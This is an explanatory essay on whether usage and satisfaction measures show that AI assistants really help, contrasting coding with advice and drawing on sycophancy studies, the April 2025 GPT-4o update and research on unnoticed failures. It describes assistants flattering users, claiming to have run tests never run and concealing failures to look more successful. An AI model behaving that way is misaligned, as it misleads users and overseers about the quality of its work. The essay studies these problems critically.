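# When use of AI assistants tracks real success: coding and other tasks with checkable results

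## What usage measures record and why they can mislead

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions, writes text or code, and carries out tasks at a user's request. Their developers release new versions often and need a way to tell whether each one is better than the last. Much of their evidence comes from users, such as how many people open the assistant, how often they return, and which answers they approve of. Outsiders may also take a product's popularity as a sign of its worth. Does people's continued use of an assistant show that it helps them?

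Repeated use of an AI assistant sometimes means that it helped, but people also return to things that flatter them, and they can't always tell when an answer was wrong. Inferring success from use looks safest in coding, because broken code tends to fail visibly.

A usage measure is any record of how people use an assistant, such as sessions, return visits, suggestions that a programmer accepts, and code that a programmer keeps. A company can collect all of this without asking users anything. A satisfaction rating is a score or thumbs-up that a user gives on request. A high rating doesn't always go with frequent use, since someone may approve of an answer and never return, or complain about a tool and still use it every day. Both kinds of measure can be collected without checking whether the work was correct.

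An outcome-verifiable task is one whose result people can test with a procedure, called a check, that does not rely on the assistant's word. For example, a programmer can run the program, and a mathematician can put a formal proof through a proof checker, which is software that goes through every step. Advice on whether to apologise to a sister has no such check, or none that anyone can run right away.

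### Pleased, finished or better off

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an assistant for a script (a short program) that removes duplicate entries from her customer list. She runs it, the list gets shorter, and she is pleased. But the task may not be done, because the script may have treated two customers at one address as the same person and deleted one of them. Even a correct script could leave her worse off than if she had never asked. She may have spent an afternoon on a job that her spreadsheet does with one button, or the script may break next year and nobody in the shop will be able to read it. Net benefit is how much better off the user is than they would have been without the assistant, after counting time, later repairs and lost understanding.

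People call an assistant "helpful" when the user is pleased, when the task is done, or when the user is better off. A thumbs-up most directly records that the user is pleased. Return visits are harder to interpret. A shop owner who asked for a script may come back because it worked, because it failed and she needs to try again, or because she likes the conversation. A very good answer can also leave her with no need to return.

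In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

A return visit is evidence that an assistant helped someone only if the people it helps come back more often than the people it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant helps half of its users and 60% of those return the next week. If only 10% of the others return, about 86% of returning users are people it helped, so a return visit is decent evidence of help. If 55% of the others return, the share is about 52%, barely more than the half we started with. A count of return visits can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't separate the users who were helped from those who weren't.

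Very heavy use may even go with worse outcomes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how ChatGPT affects emotional well-being, and the MIT Media Lab reports that extended daily use was associated with worse results. The researchers stress that this is a correlation. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, and it might be doing them no harm. Still, a developer who measured only hours of use would have counted these people as great successes.

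### What flattery does to ratings

The clearest evidence that AI models can please people without helping them comes from work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum, where readers had voted that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns, and the model was sycophantic for only some of them.

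Participants who got the sycophantic replies rated them roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher, both in the live chat and in the imagined dispute for which this comparison was reported. Ratings and intended usage therefore both favoured the sycophantic model. Yet in the imagined disputes, where the forum had judged them wrong, participants who read its replies came away 62% and 43% more convinced that they were in the right, and 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. In the live chat, they were 25% more convinced and 10% less willing.

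In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI always wrote it. Participants rated the reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed their judgment just as much.

Participants said they intended to return, but nobody checked whether they did. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply, so part of the gap may come from dislike of being contradicted. In the live chat, no one knew who had been at fault, which makes it harder to say that a person who left feeling vindicated was worse off. The imagined disputes give stronger evidence that such a person was worse off, if one trusts the forum's verdict.

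Data from actual use show the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two academic groups, used language models to sort conversations with Claude by "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to false beliefs, or if the user hands over moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

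The same paper then examined the transcripts for signs that harm had actually happened. Approval ratings fell well below average when users had sent assistant-drafted messages that did not reflect what they wanted, and these transcripts often contain expressions of regret. But approval stayed above average when users had taken on false beliefs. The likeliest explanation, which the paper also gives, is that people who have absorbed a false belief often don't know it. A rating therefore can't reflect a harm that the user mistakes for a good answer.

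These figures deserve some caution, since people who rate conversations are not typical users and each rating covers a whole conversation, not a single reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. This suggests that one route to undeserved approval is rare when people talk to an assistant about software. It does not show that the coding help was good, because the study did not test whether any code worked.

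### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers use these signals to test new models and can also use them in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of ChatGPT's model goes through tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests, and hands-on sessions with experienced staff, informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small number of users and compares how it does on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of usage. Before this stage, during training, a developer can also use approval ratings to adjust the model to produce more of the replies that score well.

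In April 2025, both uses went wrong in a single update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal, one of the scores that steer training. The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the good results. The company followed the users' positive signals and launched the update.

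*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds some details that OpenAI left vague. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company by that April. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Staff discussed the problem before launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance numbers.

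The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday the 27th, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's longer account of 2 May is more specific but also more tentative. Its early assessment is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift.

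People now cite the episode as the standard case of misleading user signals, and it mostly fits, but the public evidence is limited. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so nobody outside the company can say how strongly users preferred HH. It also published no measurement of harm to users; the evidence that the update was bad for them is the company's own judgment and a great many complaints. Those complaints were user feedback too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users objected right away, including one whose deliberately silly business idea about soggy cereal the chatbot had praised. Some users therefore caught the problem and complained in writing, while average clicks and return visits had favored HH. The typical user, who didn't complain, may have gone on liking HH until it was withdrawn.

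Later events suggest that these measures still influenced OpenAI. The version it restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the time. In August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users felt that they had lost a friend. That October, according to the same newspaper, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, in a message that linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A devoted minority kept using GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) put this group at perhaps 100,000 people a day when OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, and many of them protested. They may have been loyal because GPT-4o did them good or because they liked being agreed with, and the usage figures would be the same in either case.

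### Why coding might be different

Everything so far has concerned conversation and advice, where the user's own impression is often the only verdict available. Programming has its own routines for testing work and recording what people keep, and a few terms come up constantly:

- A **test suite** is a collection of small programs that run a project's code on known cases and report whether it behaves as the programmers expect.
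- A **commit** is a saved set of changes to a project's code, with a note on what changed.
- A **pull request** is a proposal to add such changes to the version that a team shares, which colleagues can read and criticise first.
- To **merge** a pull request is to accept it, so that the changes become part of the shared version.
- A **coding agent** is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming request.
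- **Vibe coding** is programming in which the agent writes nearly all the code and the user mainly gives instructions.

A merged pull request is a stricter usage measure than a return visit because it means that somebody decided to keep the work, usually after having a chance to run it.

The case for treating coding as an exception depends heavily on users seeing when code fails. According to this argument, a program either does what the user asked or it doesn't, and flattery can't make it run. When the assistant writes bad code, the program crashes or fails a test, and users who see this often enough go elsewhere. Those who stay must therefore be getting code that works, so continued use should be good evidence of success in coding, unlike in advice about a quarrel. But the shop owner's script ran without an error message and did shorten the list, so the owner could have missed a mistake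 in it.

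## Why usage should track success when results can be checked

The shop owner might have stopped using the assistant if she had known that its script deleted a real customer. Those who trust usage in coding assume that people like her usually find out, and their argument needs a few other things to be true as well. Set out in full, it has five conditions:

1. A check can settle whether the result is right.
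2. The user notices when the result is wrong.
3. The check covers what the user needs.
4. The verdict arrives before the user decides whether to continue.
5. The user is free to leave, and blames the assistant for the failure.

When all five conditions hold, a developer who sees more people staying with one of two assistants has good reason to think that assistant does more of their tasks correctly. But any condition can fail on its own, and the effect on usage depends on which one fails.

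### How each condition can fail

Programmers and mathematicians have checks that can settle many of their results. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, notes that programmers already test AI-written code with unit tests, small programs that each test one piece of code, and that mathematicians check AI-written proofs with Lean, a proof checker. Without a check, users can judge a result only by their impression of it, so continued use shows at most that the impression was good. People disagree about how common usable checks are. The forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) traces its author's differences with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to Christiano's supposed view that verifying solutions is generally easy. Usage should be informative about a lot of work besides coding if that view is right, but it may mislead even in parts of coding if the view is wrong.

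A check does little good if nobody runs it or reads the result. The detection rate, d, is the share of an assistant's failures that the user notices. When d is low, good and bad assistants keep their users at nearly the same rate. The detection rate can fall as people hand over more work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that someone who can judge one agent's output well may not have time to judge a hundred agents working at once.

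Coverage is the share of the user's needs that the check tests. If the shop owner tries her script only on customers with different surnames, she won't learn what it does to a married couple who share one. When coverage is low, usage still tracks success at whatever the check tests, so an assistant that is good at that and poor at everything else can become very popular.

Delay matters because people have to decide whether to keep using an assistant before they know everything about its work. A company that renews its subscription in December, for example, can't take account of a bug that surfaces in March. Catalini and colleagues include this delay in their model, where the cost of verifying a task is w × t / S. Here w is the price of an expert's time, t is the time until the outcome is known, and S is the expert's experience. The delay ranges from milliseconds, for the error message a programmer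 gets when code can't be turned into a working program, to years, for an investment in a start-up. A long delay raises the cost even if the checking takes ten minutes, because somebody is answerable for the error for as long as it stays hidden. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often guess the outcome without waiting.

Catalini and colleagues also say that the first AI systems to spread widely did so where people could verify the output in seconds, such as in chat, images and short bursts of code. They don't test this observation, and chat seems a poor example of it. People can read a chatbot's advice in seconds, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that reading it isn't enough to verify it.

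Finally, a user who notices a failure must be able to act on it. Employees whose company requires an assistant will keep using it whether or not it helps. Users must also blame the right thing. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes a participant who asked ChatGPT for help with a piece of software and kept trusting ChatGPT after its instructions relied on a "Zigzag" menu option that didn't exist. Someone in that position may think they have the wrong version of the software or asked badly. People also make the opposite mistake, as when a programmer blames the assistant for a bug that was already in the project.

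### What buyers can and can't judge

The idea that repeat purchases reveal quality comes from economics. In 1970, Phillip Nelson divided the qualities of a product into two kinds, a division he restated in *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974). Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before they buy, but they can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, only afterwards. For experience qualities, Nelson wrote, buyers control the market mainly by choosing whether to buy a brand again. Their best strategy is to try a certain number of brands and stay with the best. Someone who tries three coding assistants and keeps the one whose programs work is following this strategy. The case for trusting usage as a sign of success in coding treats working code as an experience quality.

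Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after the purchase. Car repair is the usual example. Chiu and Karni (2020) write in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that if the car runs, its owner knows that the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. The mechanic might have replaced the engine when a small adjustment would have been enough. Repeat business can't do much to prevent this, because an owner who bought a needless new engine is satisfied and comes back.

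It helps if the buyer is also an expert. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's family member to have one of seven major kinds of surgery. This suggests that surgeons recommend fewer operations to patients who can question the advice, though doctors and their families may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

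A user who asks a coding agent to fix a bug is in much the same position as the car owner, because the diagnosis and the repair come from the same source. Suppose the shop's website is slow and the agent rewrites the whole checkout page, when changing one line would have been enough. The shop's owner is pleased that the page is now fast, but she can't tell that she also has 2,000 new lines of code that somebody will have to maintain.

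Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin their article with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. Programmers can do better, since the project's saved history shows every line that the agent changed. But this only helps people who can read code. An experienced programmer may see at once that the rewrite was excessive, so the same repair can have mostly experience qualities for the programmer and mostly credence qualities for the shop owner. The comparison with mechanics applies to what a buyer can see, but not to the seller's motives. The economists are mainly concerned with sellers who know what the customer needs and profit by supplying something else, while an assistant can do a poor repair without any such motive.

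### One program, two kinds of quality

A single program can be an experience good in one respect and a credence good in another. Users can find out whether it runs by running it, but finding out whether it is secure is much harder, because a program with a security hole behaves normally until someone attacks it, and the attacker may leave no obvious trace. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that imports documents from archives, which are files that bundle other files together. The program may work every time a user tests it with an ordinary archive and still let a specially made one write files where it shouldn't.

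Wu and colleagues gave six leading coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked, and further tests checked whether an attack on the finished program succeeded. The agents wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but even the best of them wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. A user who only checks whether the program works could therefore be satisfied with most of this code and unaware that much of it is unsafe. The figures don't estimate how much everyday code is insecure, because every task concerned a place where a real project had been vulnerable, and the researchers favoured difficult cases.

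An earlier benchmark, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), also found that working code was often insecure. The agent that solved the most tasks produced working solutions for 57% of them, but 79.3% of those solutions were insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one way this happens. In ten of the cases it examined, the agent had written a password or secret key directly into the code, where anyone with access to the code can read it. The rest of the login system was often correct, which made the mistake easy to miss.

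Continued use of a coding agent can therefore be decent evidence that its programs run but almost no evidence that they are secure. Users could pay for a security review, which would reveal some of the flaws they would otherwise miss. But the agent's popularity would reflect how secure its code was only if users did this routinely and used the agent less when reviews found problems.

### Why checkable tasks are also easier to train for

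Checkable results help developers as well as users. In a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the verifier's law. It rests on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is trained to favour whatever scored well. If a program can score the attempts, the developer can run and grade very large numbers of them.

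Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train for:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond just passing or failing them.

Some of these properties closely resemble the conditions for trusting usage. Fast checks help with delay, and a check that closely follows quality has good coverage. So assistants might be at their best in the same tasks where usage is most informative. As evidence, Wei says that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and that nearly all of these have the first four properties. But he also says that benchmarks without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. We can therefore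 learn much less from this record about tasks that are hard to check, since few people have measured AI's performance on them.

The law is about how good assistants become, while the argument from usage is about whether users can tell how good they are. A developer may be able to check a result that the user can't. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with a way to check the answer, such as a coding task with tests attached, from problems that need privileged information to check, such as a mathematics competition question whose answer key only the trainer has. Training on the competition question can work very well, but a student who later asks the assistant a similar question will still have no answer key.

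In one of Wei's examples, a team of engineers takes years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly verify that the site works properly. Whether that is true depends on what counts as working. A layperson can see that photographs load and messages arrive, but not whether strangers can read those messages.

### A model of noticed and unnoticed failures

Simple arithmetic shows how much noticing matters. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any study. Suppose an assistant gets a share p of its tasks right and fails at the rest, 1 − p. Users notice a share d of the failures and take the others for successes. The share of tasks that look successful is then:

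apparent success = 1 − d(1 − p)

Suppose assistant A gets 80% of its tasks right (p = 0.8) and assistant B gets 60% right (p = 0.6). Out of 100 tasks each, A fails at 20 and B fails at 40. If users notice 90% of failures, they notice 18 of A's and 36 of B's, so 82 of A's tasks and 64 of B's look fine. If users notice only 10% of failures, 98 of A's tasks and 96 of B's look fine. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that when users notice the same fraction d of failures for both assistants, the apparent gap is d times the real one. Here, the real gap of 20 points shrinks to 18 in the first case and 2 in the second.

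| Illustrative assumption | A's apparent score | B's apparent score |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice 90% of failures | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Users notice 10% of failures | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Users notice 20%, and B's manner is worth 5 points | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Users notice 90% of A's failures and 40% of B's | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Suppose every user leaves an assistant at the first failure they notice. After five tasks, with d at 0.9, A has kept 37% of its users and B has kept 11%. With d at 0.1, A has kept 90% and B 82%. In the second case, about nine in ten of B's remaining users have had at least one wrong result without noticing.

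Assistant A still comes out ahead at d = 0.1, so a company with millions of sessions might be able to rank the two correctly, but one person trying both would find it very hard. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 90 tasks with each assistant when d is 0.9, and more than 1,100 with each when d is 0.1.

Large numbers of users don't help, however, if something other than success also affects people's choices. Suppose people like B's pleasant manner enough to treat its success rate as 5 points higher than it looks. A's lead is 20 points multiplied by d, so when d is below 0.25, the lead is less than 5 points and B is more popular. More data then only makes the company surer of the wrong answer. *Evaluation of search, experience and credence attributes*, a marketing study, found a similar effect with brands. Trying a product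 reduced the advantage that its brand name gave it in buyers' eyes but did not eliminate it.

The example so far assumes that users notice the same share of each assistant's failures, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose that A's scripts stop with an error message when they meet a record they can't handle, while B's scripts skip the record and carry on. Users might notice 90% of A's failures and only 40% of B's. They then notice 18 of A's 20 failures per 100 tasks and 16 of B's 40, so B appears to succeed 84% of the time and A 82%. Because B fails twice as often as A, it looks better whenever the share of its failures that users notice is less than half the share for A. This can happen even when d is as high as 0.4 and manner has no effect.

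Misplaced blame also shrinks the apparent gap. If users wrongly count a share f of the good results as failures, the apparent gap becomes (d − f) times the real one. With d at 0.9 and f at 0.2, A's apparent lead falls from 18 points to 14. So someone who blames the assistant for everything that goes wrong is a worse judge than the detection rate alone suggests.

### Three cases

Suppose the shop owner asks for a script that prints address labels, and it crashes as soon as she runs it. This comes close to meeting all five conditions. She sees the error message within a second, a script that prints nothing is useless to her, and she can try another assistant that afternoon. The condition most likely to fail is the one about blame, since the script may be fine and her computer may lack software it needs. Even here, a simple count of messages would mislead a developer, since the shop owner may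 respond to the failure by sending more messages, pasting the error back into the chat and asking again.

A legal summary is much harder to check. A tenant might ask what her lease says about moving out early. She can check some of the answer herself, such as the notice period, but she would need a lawyer to tell her whether the summary omits or misreads an important clause, and lawyers may disagree until a court decides. She asked because she found the lease hard to follow, so she is poorly equipped to notice a mistake. Checking the summary may also take more effort than producing it, just as Wei notes that essays can take longer to fact-check than to write. If the summary is wrong, she may not find out until months after moving out, when the landlord keeps her deposit, and she may blame the landlord.

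*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) looks at how Reddit users treat legal advice from AI. A minority checked it by comparing several models' answers, and some asked an online community before acting. Others acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. Reddit users may not be typical, and comparing models is a weak check if the models all make the same mistake. Still, if people choose legal advice for its tone, its popularity mostly reflects that tone rather than whether the advice is correct.

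The most awkward case for the argument is a task that looks like ordinary coding but whose errors are hard to detect. For example, a company with two million customers asks an agent to change how its database stores addresses, and the change loses one record in ten thousand, or 200 in total. The program runs without errors, and a test on a few dozen made-up customers will very probably pass. A careful employee might pick 100 customers at random from the old copy and look them up in the new one, but this has only about a 1% chance of finding a missing record. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 lookups.

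Comparing every old record with every new one would reveal any losses. But somebody has to think of that check and write it, and Wei notes that some data-processing programs take as long to verify as to write. If nobody does, customers will complain one at a time over the following months, and the company may blame each complaint on a clerk's error. The detection rate is then close to zero, so an agent that loses records will keep its users about as well as one that doesn't. At a company that always compares the two copies, the detection rate is close to one, and the same task meets the conditions very well. What users check can therefore matter as much as whether the task is coding.

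### Competence is not honesty

Even when all five conditions hold, usage is evidence that an assistant is competent at the tasks people give it, but not, by itself, that the assistant is honest. An assistant may, for instance, write a program that works perfectly but claim to have run tests that it never ran. A user who checks only the program has no reason to stop using the assistant. Usage also doesn't show that the bill is accurate. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that companies selling access to language models have the opportunity and a strong financial incentive to overcharge, because customers can't easily verify the quantity they are paying for.

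When users rely on an assistant to tell them about its failures, it can even lose users by being honest. Suppose an assistant gets 80% of its tasks right and reports every failure. Users see it succeed 80% of the time. If the same assistant reported none of its failures and users caught only 40% of them, it would appear to succeed 92% of the time. Users might value honesty enough to make up for those 12 points, but only if they could learn that the less honest assistant was failing just as often.

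## Whether users notice when the assistant fails

Measuring the share of failures that users notice requires finding the failures they missed as well as the ones they caught. Complaints and bad ratings reveal only the ones they caught, so someone has to check the conversations for mistakes regardless of how the user reacted. People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so researchers use AI models to check them, and much of the evidence on this question is one model's assessment of another model's work.

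### Failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, took this approach with WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats without names. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, dropped immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial chats, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

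A failure counts as invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of a problem. It counts as visible if the user corrected the assistant, got annoyed or repeated the request. A conversation counts as mixed if the user reacted to some problems but not others. A failure occurred in 63% of the conversations. By these definitions, the failures were invisible in 79% of those conversations, visible in 12% and mixed in 9%.

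Potts and Sudhof first had models judge whole transcripts, but the judgments differed too often, so they labeled the conversations in two steps instead. In the first step, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) went through each conversation turn by turn and marked which of 63 signals it contained. Fifty signals concern the assistant, such as a factual error, and 13 concern the user, such as a correction or a sign of frustration. In the second step, a model given only a short list of these signals judged whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted. Opus 4.6 produced the final labels for all 100,000 conversations.

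Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict on 94% of a sample of 10,000 conversations with this method, compared with 86% when they worked from the transcripts. The method is therefore consistent, but it may not be accurate. Both models read the same list of signals, which left them less room to disagree, and Potts and Sudhof don't report how often the final labels matched a person's.

The models also agreed more closely on whether the user had corrected the assistant (0.70) than on whether the assistant had made a factual error (0.49), on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the finding that users seldom object is probably more reliable than the finding that 63% of the conversations failed.

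### Users who leave without complaining

The 79% will include some failures that users noticed. The most common type of invisible failure in the study is what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user stops writing before the problem is solved. Some of these users will have believed a wrong answer, and others will have seen at once that it was useless and gone to a search engine, but the transcript looks the same in both cases.

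The data therefore show only that users noticed some or all of the problem in at least 21% of the failed conversations (the visible and mixed ones together). The rate could be several times higher if many of the users who stayed silent also noticed.

Single-turn chats raise the share of failures that are invisible. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message, so they had no opportunity to object to the reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell from 79% to 50%. Longer conversations are a fairer test of whether users react, but they may overstate how often users notice failures, because spotting a mistake is a reason to write a second message.

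Two other common types of failure bear more directly on whether users notice. In a "confidence trap", the assistant states something false with full certainty and the user accepts it. In a "silent mismatch", it answers a different question from the one the user meant, plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it. Each type appeared in more conversations than plainly visible failures did, which appeared in 7,632. But in a single-turn chat, "accepts it" can only mean that the user didn't reply.

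The models in WildChat are also old. To see whether the results would hold today, Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-turn prompts. Two were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1, and the other two were the Opus and Sonnet versions of Claude 4.6. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but the great majority of failures were still invisible.

The re-run is evidence that assistants now fail less often on these prompts, although the drop may be somewhat overstated. Opus 4.6 was far more capable than the models that wrote the original replies, which helped it find their mistakes, but in the re-run it was grading its own answers and those of comparable models. The re-run isn't evidence about whether users notice failures, because no user saw the new answers. Nobody could object to them, so nearly all the failures had to be classed as invisible.

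### Programming compared with other subjects

Potts and Sudhof also sorted the conversations by subject to see which kinds of failure go with which subjects. For each pairing, they compared how often it occurred with how often it would occur if subject and kind of failure were unrelated. Suppose 10% of failed conversations were about software and 12% of failures were visible. If the two were unrelated, 1.2% of failed conversations would be about software and have a visible failure. If the true figure were 2.4%, visible failures would be twice as common in software as expected.

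Among the ten most common subjects, visible failure was most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to the work being easy to verify and to most of its users being experts, who can spot mistakes and tend to object to them. Silent mismatches were most strongly associated with creative writing and, to a lesser extent, user interface design. Interface design often involves code too, but a page can load correctly and still not be what the user had in mind.

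This directly supports the claim that coding is different, and it comes from people using an assistant for their own purposes. The difference runs in the expected direction, but users could still miss most programming failures. The association would appear even if they caught only 20% of failures in programming and 10% elsewhere. The measure also tends to exaggerate small differences, and Potts and Sudhof say that the contrasts between subjects are weaker, but still present, when they use plain proportions.

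Factors other than verifiability and expertise might also explain the pattern. Conversations about code may run longer, which would give users more chances to complain. In 2023, ChatGPT users typically had to copy the code, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat, so a crash would usually show up in the transcript. A coding agent runs the code itself and can fix a crash before the user sees it. Users of agents may therefore encounter fewer failures overall, but a larger share of those failures may be ones that produce no obvious error.

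### What experience adds

If programmers notice failures partly because of their expertise, less expert users of the same tool should be worse at noticing them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence from about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Here too, a model read the transcripts.

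The study defines success in two ways. For judged success, the model classifies whether the user succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. For verified success, the session must be judged successful and also contain at least one hard sign of success, such as a passing test suite or a commit that matches the work. A session is "troubled" if it contains firm evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. A troubled session counts as abandoned if it failed and ended with no code written.

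The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse. Anthropic then compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, of similar value.

| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
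|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success in troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% |
| Troubled sessions abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and experts do only slightly better. Knowing the subject also seems to matter more than being a programmer. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, and who catches the unusual case that it gets wrong at the end of the month. Similarly, a shop owner who knows that two of her customers share an address is well placed to notice when a script merges them, even if she can't read code.

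But experts may leave more evidence of their successes than novices do, without succeeding much more often. Experienced users tend to ask for tests and commit finished work, which helps a judged success count as verified. A novice whose script works may close the window without doing either. The rating method makes this hard to rule out, because a request to run the tests can raise both a user's expertise score and the chance that the session contains a passing test. Anthropic raises a related worry about managers, who had the highest verified success of any occupation. Verification depends partly on users confirming that they got what they wanted, and managers may be more likely to say so.

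On the looser measure, a session can count as at least a partial success without any test or commit. By that measure, 23% of novices' sessions failed, compared with 8 or 9% for intermediate users and above. Extra evidence probably explains some of the gap in verified success, but novices also seem to get worse results. That isn't certain, because a model has less evidence to use when a transcript contains no tests and may rate vague sessions lower.

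The abandonment figures show that novices notice one kind of failure, when the agent gets stuck and produces nothing. The study doesn't follow people after they abandon a session, so it can't show whether they also stop using the product. If abandoning a session makes novices less likely to return, the remaining users will increasingly be those who know how to get good work out of the agent. Their success rate would then be a poor guide to what a newcomer can expect.

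Neither measure is good at finding the failures that users miss. Suppose a script deletes a real customer's record, and the owner thanks Claude and saves the result. Unless something in the transcript reveals the mistake, the model will probably record a success. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't measure real-world outcomes, including whether anyone later uses the code. At every level of expertise, roughly six in ten sessions were at least partly successful but did not count as verified successes, either because the job was incomplete or because there was no hard evidence that it was done.

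### An experiment with 76 programmers

Unlike these studies, an experiment can test the finished work. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 programmers 25 minutes for one of two tasks. Some had to write Python code that manages projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and the others had to set up a database and query it from a Java program. Most participants were students, though three-quarters had done an internship or worked in industry. Sixty-two could use any AI assistant they liked, and the other 14 could use none.

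Only 10 people (13%) got every part of their job right. Yet those with AI were more satisfied with the quality of their solutions, with an average score of 3.06 against 1.57 for those without. They also rated their own success higher and felt more confident about solving similar problems.

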